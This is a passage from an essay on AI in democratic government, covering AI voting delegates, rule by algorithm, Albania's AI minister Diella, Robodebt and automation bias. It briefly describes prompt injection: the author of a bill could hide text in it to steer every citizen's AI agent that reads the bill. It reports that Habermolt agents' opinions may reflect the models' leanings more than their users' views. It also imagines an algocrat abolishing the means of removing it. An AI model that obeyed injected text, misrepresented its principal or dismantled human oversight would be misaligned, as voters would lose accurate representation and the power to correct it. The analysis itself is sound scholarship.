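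Low and colleagues rely on users revising their agents' opinions to catch misrepresentation, but of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote. A correction also changes only what the agent does next. If the agent has misstated its user's views in twenty past discussions, she has to find and fix each misstatement herself, so users with the most active agents have the most to correct.

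### How well a model predicts a person

Gudiño-Rosero's dissertation reports a test of whether language models can predict individual political choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website made 8,719 choices between random pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. A typical choice was between investing in clean energy and expanding a subsidised-pharmacy scheme. The researchers, who included Hidalgo, trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education, location and political leaning.

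The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, and three others scored between 69% and 71%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models also usually did better than assuming that left-wing people always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing people always pick Bolsonaro's. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so party loyalty couldn't predict the choice, the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time. This is decent support for Gudiño-Rosero's complaint about bundles, because the models had picked up preferences that can't be predicted from a party label.

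These figures probably understate what a personal delegate could do now. The work first appeared in 2024, and its models are long out of date. They also had no record of the person's earlier choices, which a real delegate would have. On the other hand, a choice between two proposals is in some ways easier to predict than a vote for or against one, because somebody who prefers pharmacies to clean energy may want both, or neither. The models were also inconsistent in some cases, giving the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

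The models did better at estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of participants accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with everyone. Adding a model's predictions for some of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. Mistakes about individuals can partly cancel out in a total, so a model that is useful for polling may still vote the wrong way on behalf of a particular citizen.

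Whether AI delegates' mistakes cancel out in a vote depends on how evenly they fall on the two sides. Suppose delegates vote on behalf of 100,000 people, 52,000 of whom support a measure. If the delegates misread 10% of each side, they cast 5,200 supporters' votes against the measure and 4,800 opponents' votes for it. The measure passes with 51.6% of the vote. Even if they misread 30% of each side, it would pass with 50.8%.

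If the delegates instead misread 15% of supporters and 5% of opponents, the measure loses 7,800 votes and gains 2,400. It gets 46.6% and fails, although most people support it. The delegates misread 10,200 people in this case and 10,000 when they misread 10% of each side, so their overall accuracy is almost the same. A supplier could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy for both systems.

The evidence suggests that errors would be uneven. All six models in the Brazilian test were more accurate for liberal participants than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with college education than for people without it. A measure that appeals mainly to conservatives without degrees would therefore tend to lose more votes to error than it gained. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found a different bias when Google's Gemini recommended parties to German voters. Gemini's advice matched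 an expert model for just under 70% of respondents, but it seemed to recommend the right-wing AfD too often and smaller parties, such as Die Linke and the BSW, too rarely. Because the direction of the bias can differ between systems and countries, no single correction would work everywhere.

A delegate could abstain or ask its owner when it is unsure. This would prevent some errors, but if a model predicts conservatives' views less accurately, their delegates will abstain more often and fewer of their votes will be cast.

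Suppliers would also have to decide whether to round each predicted vote to yes or no or leave it as a probability before adding up the votes, a choice Fulay and colleagues describe. If a model gives each of 100 similar people a 60% chance of supporting a measure, rounding produces 100 votes in favour and none against. Adding the probabilities produces 60 to 40, which is probably much closer to how they would have voted. But then each person has cast six-tenths of a vote for the measure and four-tenths against, which few people would recognise as their own decision.

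### Views that debate would change

A delegate that matches its owner's views perfectly could still represent her badly if debate would have changed her mind. Lechterman explains that, for many theorists of democracy, people work out what they really want partly by exchanging reasons in public, which helps them separate considered views from impulses and prejudices. Owners miss this if their delegates debate for them. A delegate trained on what someone thought about sewage fines in January may vote that way in June, after a debate that would have changed her mind.

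One reply is that people can update their delegates. Fulay and colleagues want fresh input from shareholders at regular intervals and before important meetings, and Low and colleagues suggest that a user might change her mind after reading the statement the agents agreed on. But so few people revised anything on Habermolt that this looks optimistic. When someone did, Low and colleagues couldn't tell whether she had changed her mind or was correcting the agent's mistake.

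A better reply is that most citizens already leave most bills to MPs, who often vote with their party, instead of debating the bills themselves. On an obscure amendment about water meters, a citizen without a frozen opinion would realistically have no opinion. The objection is much stronger on questions people would have argued about with colleagues and relatives, such as assisted dying or going to war. Delegates would do least harm if they handled minor questions and citizens kept the contested ones, as Lavi's model allows. Someone would still have to decide which questions are minor, and the amendments in sewage bills suggest that this isn't always obvious in advance.

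Fulay and colleagues raise the possibility that models could simulate a debate and its effect on each person, but call it an open question. Even if the simulation succeeded, the person herself would not have been persuaded, and her delegate could vote against her opinion because of an argument she had never heard.

### Who controls the delegates

A company that supplied delegates to millions of people could influence many votes with one software change, even unintentionally. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, scoring 0.745 against 0.649 on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Low and colleagues think the models' own leanings may be replacing what the agents know about their users. They had only 33 opinions from topic interviews,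 and similar wording need not mean similar votes, but the similarity is still a concern in a system meant to capture how people's views differ.

Gudiño-Rosero argues that competition reduces the risk of manipulation or capture, because hundreds of language models are available and a citizen who distrusts one supplier can switch to another. Lavi adds that much of the technology is open source, and that citizens could choose which sources of information their delegates rely on. These choices should help against a company that openly favours one party, but switching depends on noticing that something is wrong. They would also do less about habits that models share. Agents that Habermolt's users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another as the ones on the site.

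Outsiders could also try to steer the delegates. Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that changes the behaviour of a model reading it. If every citizen's agent reads every bill, whoever writes a bill can put such text in it and reach all the agents at once.

Lavi also worries about privacy, because a delegate needs a detailed record of its owner's politics, and secret ballots exist to prevent anyone from having one. She replies that armies and banks protect their systems, that many people already share their politics online, and that secrecy would matter less if power were widely distributed. These replies seem to understate the risk, because posting an opinion is different from handing over a complete file, and the secret ballot also protects people from employers and relatives.

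Her most serious worry is that powerful people would have to build the system and then give up their power to it. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager: the model certainly won't be adopted if nobody develops it, but there is at least a small chance if somebody does. The wager leaves out the possibility that a government could build the delegates, keep control of them, and then claim that every citizen had voted for its laws.

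Even without government involvement, the company that supplies an AI representative can have a power over it that voters lack. Miller's VIC ran on OpenAI's technology, and during the campaign OpenAI cut off his access to ChatGPT, saying he had broken its rules. Had Miller already been mayor, OpenAI could have ended VIC's role in Cheyenne's government within hours, while voters would normally have had to wait for the next election.

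## Legitimacy: whether better laws would justify rule by machine

AI candidates and personal delegates are at least supposed to do what voters want. The algocrat that Lechterman imagines would govern by its own view of justice, and would decide for itself which of people's preferences were worth considering. The argument for letting it do so has three premises:

1. The quality of its results is what justifies an authority.
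2. A machine could reliably produce better results than any human legislature.
3. No cost of handing power to the machine would outweigh that gain.

If all three premises are true, the machine should rule. People who accept the premise about results, called instrumentalists, value democracy because it tends to protect rights, settle conflicts peacefully and make people richer. Lechterman argues that a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to hand power to a machine that did these things better. No such machine exists yet, but that objection will weaken as models improve.

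### Whether knowing best gives a right to rule

Philosophers debated "epistocracy", or rule by the people who know most, long before anyone debated rule by machine. John Stuart Mill wanted a mild version, in which every citizen would have a vote and educated citizens would have extra ones. According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher David Estlund finds three claims in most defences of epistocracy: some political questions have correct answers, some people know more of those answers than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them authority. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third.

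In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that people who know better are therefore entitled to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than her patient about what is wrong with him, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

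Estlund argues that the justification for political authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He excludes people who are crazy or vicious, such as those who think their own race should rule, but he doesn't exclude people for being wrong. So even if the pope knows God's will, a state may not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. Similarly, someone could reasonably doubt that a machine knows what justice requires, and on Estlund's view her doubt would count against the machine's authority even if she were mistaken.

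He also cares about results. If fairness were all that mattered, he points out, a state could save money by flipping a coin instead of holding elections. He compares democratic laws to jury verdicts. A proper verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials are better than chance at identifying the guilty, and all reasonable people can see this. He thinks democratic laws bind for a similar reason.

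An obvious reply to Estlund is that majorities boss people around too. In an exchange published by Cato Unbound (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan told him that "because I know best" seems a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would defeat democracy along with every other plausible system. This is a serious problem for Estlund, but majority rule has one advantage, which is that a losing voter can obey the law without accepting that the winners are wiser than she is. If a machine rules because it knows best, she has to either accept that it does or see its laws as mere force.

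Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports Jason Brennan's view that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, and that epistocracy is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. Even if he is right, a reason to exclude incompetent rulers does not by itself justify appointing any particular replacement.

An instrumentalist could also use Estlund's theory against him. Estlund thinks a government can have authority over people who never consented, if it would have been morally wrong of them to refuse. If a machine had predicted the effects of every bill for 30 years with few errors, and had warned of two epidemics that the legislature then failed to contain, it might well be morally wrong to refuse to let it govern.

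Estlund replies to Mill in *Why Not Epistocracy* that everyone may agree that education improves judgement and still reasonably suspect that educated people as a group have biases that cancel out the benefit. He could similarly argue that a machine with an excellent record of prediction might have bad aims, which a test of prediction wouldn't reveal.

Still, *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection doesn't block every form of epistocracy, and the objection looks weakest where the ruler's superiority is enormous and obvious. Estlund recounts that Aristotle normally expected a group that included the wisest person to decide better than that person alone, much as several top students working together would beat the best of them in an exam. But Aristotle thought it ridiculous for others to rule over someone so wise that he had nothing to gain from consulting anybody. By this standard,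 a machine has no claim to rule alone as long as people can still improve its laws.

### Equality and authorship

Many philosophers value democracy apart from its results, often because it treats people as equals. Giving some people more political power than others suggests that they are wiser or worthier, while giving everyone an equal vote suggests that nobody is. This explains what is wrong with a monarchy, or with Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Lechterman doubts that it explains what would be wrong with an algocrat, because an algocrat isn't a person, wouldn't live among its subjects and wouldn't enjoy a dictator's privileges, so being subject to it wouldn't make anyone another person's inferior.

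His doubt depends on there being no people behind the machine. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, considers the suggestion that the people who design such systems would be the real rulers, but finds no comfort in it because it only turns rule by algorithm back into rule by experts. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, makes a similar point about the AI company Anthropic, which trains its models on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. Abiri argues that a company that does this is in effect telling the public to trust it with political choices.

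If an algocrat's developers could change its principles after it took office, they would be the social superiors that Lechterman's description leaves out. An instrumentalist could avoid this by stipulating that nobody can change the principles, but then nobody could correct a mistake.

Democracy may also matter because it lets citizens see the law as their own work, which is why Lechterman worries about alienation. The instrumentalist can reply that citizens hardly write their laws now, since they inherit most of them and a single vote almost never decides who wins a seat. But a citizen who dislikes an inherited law can campaign, sometimes successfully, to repeal it. Under an algocrat, she could only submit evidence and hope that it led to a change. Lechterman admits it is unclear how much this is worth, and many people might give it up for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

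Instrumentalists can also count equality and authorship as results. Danaher discusses a simpler case. If only results matter, a more accurate verdict would seem to justify a court's cruelty to a witness, but an instrumentalist can reply that the witness's suffering is itself a bad result. (Danaher prefers to judge procedures and outcomes together, which avoids having to decide where one stops and the other starts.) Counting equality and authorship as results preserves the premise that results justify authority, but makes it harder to show that a machine would produce better ones. If having a say in the law is one of the results, an algocrat's laws must be much better in other respects to make up for its loss.

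### Who decides what counts as a better law

Showing that a machine makes better laws requires a way to measure how good a law is. Suppose one version of the British water bill cuts sewage discharges by 60% and costs the average household an extra £40 a year, while another cuts them by 30% and costs an extra £10. Even if a machine predicted all four figures perfectly, that wouldn't settle which law is better, because the answer depends on whether the extra cut of 30 percentage points is worth £30 a year. Any benchmark of good law has to include a value judgment like this, and whoever makes it has taken a side on a question that would occupy much of the MPs' debate at second reading.

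Asking people what they want doesn't get rid of the problem. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters and three options, which could be heavy fines, light fines and no fines:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Heavy fines | Light fines | No fines |
| 2 | Light fines | No fines | Heavy fines |
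| 1 | No fines | Light fines | Heavy fines |

Heavy fines win if the rule is to choose the option with the most first choices. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, light fines win by nine points to eight. Both rules are defensible, and a machine that perfectly satisfied people's preferences under one would fail under the other.

The instrumentalist's best reply is that disagreement doesn't show there is no right answer. Estlund agrees with this much, saying that if sex discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, whatever anyone thinks. Almost everyone agrees that famine and economic collapse are bad, so a machine that reliably prevented them would do better on almost any benchmark.

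That reply works well for disasters, but most bills aren't about disasters. A right answer is also of limited use if citizens can't tell who has it. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's orders don't help people who find it as hard to identify what the orders require as to judge the matter themselves. In a society with many moral outlooks, people may also have reason to follow different experts, so no expert has authority over everyone. Machines would have the same difficulty, since a devout Catholic and a committed libertarian might have good reason to trust different machines.

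Citizens could instead set the aims and leave the means to the machine. Abiri proposes that the public help write a constitution through hearings and citizens' assemblies, and that developers use it in training every leading AI model in the country. In the water example, the public could then decide what a cleaner river is worth. But people would have to keep deciding through politics what makes a law better, because their aims conflict in new ways with each new bill. Means and ends are also hard to separate, as in the choice between a tax credit and a tax deduction.

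Political decisions shape the evidence as well. *Flawed Wisdom* (Lucky, 2019) criticises defenders of epistocracy for assuming that knowledge exists independently of politics and only needs the right regime to use it. A machine can determine how often storm tanks overflow only if the tanks have monitors, and a minister who does not want that information can choose not to install them.

### What handing over could cost

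Danaher uses "algocracy" for any system of government in which algorithms organise information and so limit what people can do, even if people still take the final decision. He argues that decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.

He illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. This is efficient, and the workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions.

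Danaher argues that a state that respects its citizens as equals must let them examine the factors behind a decision before it coerces them. An instrumentalist might say that citizens, like the workers, need only know the system's general purpose, but he thinks that isn't enough. Examining those factors is hard, he says, because companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine-learning systems produce rules that their own developers often can't interpret, and each program depends on so many others that no one person follows the whole.

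The instrumentalist can answer that human officials are opaque too. Danaher takes this seriously, citing Tal Zarsky's argument that officials have biases they don't notice, and that automated decisions could therefore protect minorities. He doesn't fully endorse Zarsky's argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system. But he accepts that algorithms might be fairer as well as more accurate, and thinks a state would have to weigh those gains against the loss of understanding.

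Laws also differ from warehouse shelves in a way that helps the instrumentalist, because a machine could publish the text of every law and a language model could argue for each clause in plain English. The data-mining programs Danaher had in mind could not make such arguments. Revel and Pénigaud warn that language models can produce plausible reasons for almost anything, so the reasons given for a clause may have nothing to do with why the machine chose it. A citizen can still judge an argument on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it, but it is harder for her to find out which alternatives the machine passed over, and why.

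*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) suggests partial substitutes for full explanation: published principles for the whole system, short letters giving reasons for important decisions, and a way to contest those decisions. But the paper uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful, so these measures could persuade people to accept a ruler without giving it the right to rule.

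Having people review the machine's decisions wouldn't necessarily help either. Danaher points out that reviewers may not understand the system. If only a few experts do, everyone else has to take their word for it, and the experts become the new elite.

Danaher mentions loss of skill only in passing, but it may be a worse problem for an algocracy than opacity. When he wrote, in the mid-2010s, the best chess was played by teams of one human and one computer, and a top-ranked player could weaken a team by overruling the computer too often. Danaher feared that people who relied on AI assistants would similarly come to take advice instead of shaping their own lives. Chess is weak evidence about politics, and most citizens get little practice in lawmaking now. An instrumentalist would add that nobody needs a skill that a machine exercises better, but people would badly need this one if the machine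 began to govern poorly and they wanted to take over again.

Danaher also notes that once opaque systems dominate a field, it may be very difficult to require ones that people can understand. A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether people can reverse the decision to hand over power. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the algocrat does 2 units of good a year, and a 10% chance that it does 20 units of harm a year. Over 50 years, the expected good is 90 units. If people can remove a harmful machine after five years, the expected harm is 10 units, and the gamble looks excellent. If they can never remove it, the expected harm is 100 units, and they should refuse.

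The natural reply is to let citizens reverse the decision, for example by voting every five years on whether to keep the machine. This is a good reply, but it changes the proposal, because citizens who can dismiss the machine keep the final authority, and the machine is more like an employee than a ruler. The vote would also mean little unless the country kept an opposition ready to govern and officials who still knew how to run the government. These would cost money every year and improve nothing while the machine worked well, so a ruler that judged everything by its results might well abolish them.

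### One voter for the whole country

A more modest machine would only work out whom people would have elected, without judging what is good for them. Isaac Asimov described one in his 1955 story "Franchise". Revel and Pénigaud explain that the story was partly inspired by the computer UNIVAC, which had correctly forecast Eisenhower's landslide in 1952. Asimov's computer, Multivac, already has most of the information it needs, so it chooses one American, Norman Muller, and questions him for three hours to get the rest. According to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, the only question he remembers afterwards is what he thought of the price of eggs, and he didn't know the price. Multivac then computes the result, and the story ends with the declaration that the citizens have exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise".

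Assume that Multivac always picks the candidate who would have won a real election. The right person would then always take office, and the country would save the cost of voting, but nobody could know that the right person had won. UNIVAC's forecast was impressive because people could check it against the official vote count. Without later counts to check Multivac against, its accuracy in its first year would be little evidence of its accuracy thirty years later. The meaning of accuracy would also become increasingly unclear, since people's votes depend partly on the campaign, and there would have been no campaign.

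Even if everyone somehow knew that Multivac was right about what people want, its prediction wouldn't give the winner their permission to govern. A surgeon who correctly predicts that her patient would agree to an operation still has to ask him. She may have to rely on her best guess if he is unconscious, but a government can ask its voters.

Asking voters for this permission has effects even if the same person would take office anyway, though an instrumentalist may call it an empty ritual in that case. Before an election, politicians who must face voters have to defend what they have done. Afterwards, as Revel and Pénigaud argue, everyone can see how the votes produced the result and that each person's vote counted equally. A losing candidate can ask for a recount. Norman, by contrast, couldn't tell whether his answer about the eggs had made any difference.

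Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", which Lechterman describes, would not need even the one interview. It would use data on citizens' travel, purchases, searches, social media and even metabolic rates to infer what they want. Susskind imagines politicians using the results to make laws. Lechterman considers a further step, in which a supercomputer would propose or implement the policies itself.

This would give a much more detailed and current picture than a vote every few years, and it would include people who never vote. But behaviour is a poor guide to what people want from the law. Lechterman points out that doom-scrolling and impulse-buying may reveal people's vices more than their values. Even sensible behaviour can mislead. A man who waters his lawn during a drought may vote for a hosepipe ban because he would gladly stop if his neighbours had to stop too, but his water meter would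 show only that he uses the water. Some people's real preferences are also cruel or ignorant. To filter these out, the system would have to judge which preferences were cruel or ignorant, and that would bring it close to algocracy.

Multivac's predictions could at least be tested by holding an election. If data democracy's findings differed from a vote, its defenders would have to say which was wrong. They could trust the vote, which would make the data an elaborate opinion poll, or trust the data, in which case the state would be telling citizens that they didn't want what they had just voted for.

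### Informing a vote and replacing it

Susskind's own version avoids this conflict, because politicians can look at the data and decide otherwise. Revel and Pénigaud think AI summaries of public opinion should have the same status. They compare a good summary to a compass, which helps people find their way but doesn't prescribe a route. In support, they argue that people can't give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand, and that if a state obeys a machine because it is supposedly superintelligent, nobody will seem qualified to contest its decisions.

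An advisory machine could still contribute most of what it knows. Estlund observes that people can improve a discussion without having a vote at the end of it. He was thinking of ordinary citizens advising a wise elite, but his point applies equally well to a machine advising a legislature. The instrumentalist is right that something is lost whenever legislators ignore good advice, and if the advice is about an epidemic, the loss could be terrible. But voters can punish those legislators by electing others who listen.

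Whether a machine's advice stays advisory depends on what happens when nobody acts. Suppose a machine recommends that sewage fines start after 9 hours of discharge in a week instead of 12. Under one procedure, the limit stays at 12 unless Parliament votes for 9. Under another, it becomes 9 after 40 days unless Parliament votes against. Members can block the change either way, but under the second procedure the recommendation becomes law if they are too busy to look at it. With several hundred recommendations a year, they usually would be. Requiring members to vote for every change would prevent this, although they could still vote for whatever the machine recommends.

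## Accountability: who answers for a decision a machine helped to make

Suppose Parliament accepts a machine's advice that sewage fines should start after 9 hours of discharge in a week. Two years later, an engineer finds that the machine misread the records from the storm tanks. Water companies have paid £40 million in fines they would not have owed under a sensible limit, and they want the money back. Everyone involved in the decision has some defence. The MPs who voted for the change say they relied on the machine, the officials who ran it say Parliament made the decision, and the supplier points out that its contract did not guarantee accuracy.

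Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship with a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. When a machine helps to make a decision, it is useful to separate the duties to explain it, to correct it if it is wrong, and to bear a sanction, because machines can do much more towards the first two than the third.

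A simple program can list the readings and arithmetic behind a fine, and that list explains the fine completely. A language model's stated reasons are less reliable, as Revel and Pénigaud warn. Neither explains the choices people made about the program, such as buying it or not testing it on old records first. An MP investigating the £40 million would probably care most about those choices.

A program could also recalculate every fine in minutes, while staff might need months. But somebody first has to accept that the fines are wrong, and somebody with the legal power to cancel them has to do so and pay refunds. A government could let a program refund obvious errors automatically, but a company that disputes the program's result needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the system.

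A sanction meant to make anyone more careful has to fall on a person or an organisation. An official who might be dismissed has a motive to be careful, but there is little reason to think that the prospect of being switched off has this effect on the programs governments use today. Switching off a faulty program does prevent further damage, as dismissing a bad official does. Developers can also train a model to avoid certain mistakes, but that is closer to repairing it than punishing it.

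### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. It had started that January as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. Rama promised that decisions on public tenders would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* contrasts Diella with earlier political avatars, which were meant to propose policies or track what voters wanted. Diella would probably help choose which companies got public money.

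Diella's legal status is much weaker than the title of minister suggests. The 16-member cabinet that President Bajram Begaj approved did not include Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW adds that Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility.

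The government played parliament a video in which the avatar, Diella, argued that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). This is a poor argument, because a constitution that gives ministers duties only a person can perform doesn't need to mention flesh. The government doesn't seem to have relied on it, since it could have put Diella on the cabinet list but didn't.

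Rama's responsibility under the decree may also be narrower than it looks. He answers for setting up and running the system, but a company that unfairly loses a tender needs to know who answers for that decision. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the government never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

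So far, there may have been no decisions to answer for. DW found no evidence in October 2025 that Diella had a real decision-making role, so officials must still have been awarding the contracts. An IT specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot". Almost a year later, according to El País, the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that its staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

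Rama has since changed the plan. On 17 November 2026 he announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. He said that, contrary to what the government had first suggested, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and that losing bidders could check every page of it by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes the AI's tasks as analysing risk, preparing documents and keeping a virtual file on each business, all of which are much more modest than deciding who wins.

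If the government keeps this promise, the new plan is better for accountability than the old one. A bidder who can see the whole file can find a mistake, and officials have to be able to explain it. But the bidder also needs someone with the power to cancel the award, and it is still unclear who would have it.

Diella can't take bribes, which was Rama's original argument for it, but the people who run it can. Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the agency that built and manages Diella, and accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director but had indicted nobody by August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País reports no sign that anyone used the platform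 for wrongdoing.

An honest machine could still serve a corrupt official. Suppose a ministry wants 5,000 laptops, and an official adds a requirement that bidders must have supplied at least 4,000 laptops to the Albanian state. Only one company qualifies. The machine applies the requirement perfectly, rejects the other eleven bids, and awards the contract to the official's friend. An audit of the machine would find nothing wrong. Somebody would have to ask who wrote the requirement, so the file needs to include that person's name.

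Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, had to sue institutions run by people when she took her complaint about Diella to court. She says she never agreed to become a minister. Her lawsuit names the Council of Ministers and a state-owned company, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government denies misusing her likeness.

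### Robodebt

Diella has a title but apparently little power, while Australia's Robodebt scheme, which had no title or face, sent unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people. Robodebt used a few simple rules, not machine learning, so it shows how officials behave around an automated system rather than what modern AI does.

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held only annual figures from employers. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the Department of Human Services compared the two. When they didn't match, it asked people to explain the difference, often with payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system spread their annual pay evenly over the period of work on the tax record, often the whole year, and treated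 the result as their actual fortnightly earnings.

A simplified example shows why this produced false debts. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and claims benefits. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But her annual pay is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system attributes A$1,000 of income to each fortnight in which she reported none. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, it calculates that the state overpaid her by A$450 in each of those fortnights, and bills her A$5,850.

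Averaging gives the right answer only if a person's income is steady, and people who move in and out of benefits seldom have one. Averaging also reversed the burden of proof. Staff used to contact employers to find out what a person had earned, but now that person had to disprove a debt the department had estimated.

In a 2021 judgment, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The government had abandoned the scheme's central method in November 2019, when it conceded in another case that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

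Officials had plenty of warning. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found in July 2023 that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that the proposed averaging didn't fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet left out that advice. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only one person and the system kept sending letters to others.

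Holmes found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the finding. Holmes also criticised other ministers and senior officials, and in a sealed chapter she referred some people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It couldn't impose penalties on those who had already left. Taxpayers paid for the refunds and compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to add A$475 million to the compensation.

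Robodebt happened partly because officials trusted a computer too much. The department let an automated estimate replace evidence that staff used to collect. But anyone could have found the flaw by hand, and several people did. Frontline staff complained about false debts but had no authority to stop the scheme, and the people who had that authority had promised savings that depended on it. So a system that everyone can understand isn't enough for accountability if the people who understand it can't make anyone stop using it.

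### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think machine learning creates a harder problem, in which nobody is responsible at all. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in his 2004 paper *The Responsibility Gap*. We can fairly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had some control over it and could have foreseen it. A system that learns from data can behave in ways that neither its developers nor its users could predict or control. The machine isn't a suitable object of blame either, so when it causes harm, there may be nobody we can justly blame.

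Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), and added that punishing a machine would make sense only if it could suffer.

The harm in Robodebt was entirely predictable, so Robodebt is not an example of the gap. A better example would be a benefits office that uses a language model to assess claims. The office tests the model on 10,000 old cases, finds an error rate of 1%, and decides that the model is more accurate than its staff. After six months, the office discovers that the model has been rejecting people who describe their disability in a regional dialect. Suppose that nobody intended this and that no reasonable test would have revealed it. Who is to blame for the rejections?

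The usual reply is that whoever adopts a system is responsible for its results. The office didn't know about the dialect problem, but it knew the model would make some mistakes, and it chose to expose claimants to them for the savings. It could also have kept a quick appeals process and watched for unusual patterns of rejection. The law already treats employers this way, making them pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work even if the employer did nothing wrong.

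Matthias's defenders can answer that paying for harm isn't the same as being to blame for it. Danaher calls one version of this problem the "retribution gap": people who have been wronged want to blame someone who deserves it, but there may be no such person. This seems correct, and the adopter's duty to pay doesn't fill that gap.

Political accountability has never depended on finding a culprit for every mistake. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, though few people thought the invasion was mainly his fault. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because its tax authority, which had used an algorithm to select claims for checks, had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The sanction was not severe, since the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won an election two months later. Ministers accept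 the risk of losing office when they take the job, so it is fair to impose it on them even if they couldn't have predicted the error.

The reply is less convincing if the adopter can't get the information it needs. A small council that buys a model from a large company may have no way to find out how the model was trained or when it last changed. A more reasonable arrangement would make the council answer to its residents and give it a contract requiring the company to explain faults and pay for those it caused.

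### Whether a human final decision is enough

Governments often respond to these worries by promising that a human will make the final decision. This at least identifies someone who can answer for the decision, but it prevents mistakes only when the human rejects the machine's wrong answers.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. Students with the aid missed about 40% of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it missed about 3% of the same problems. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although they could see reliable instruments that contradicted it.

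Evidence from students in a simulator may not apply to civil servants, but there is some evidence from real offices. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the researcher Jędrzej Niklas reports that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, partly because they lacked time and feared their supervisors. The low rate could also mean that the program was nearly always right, but that would be surprising for a short questionnaire about someone's whole working life.

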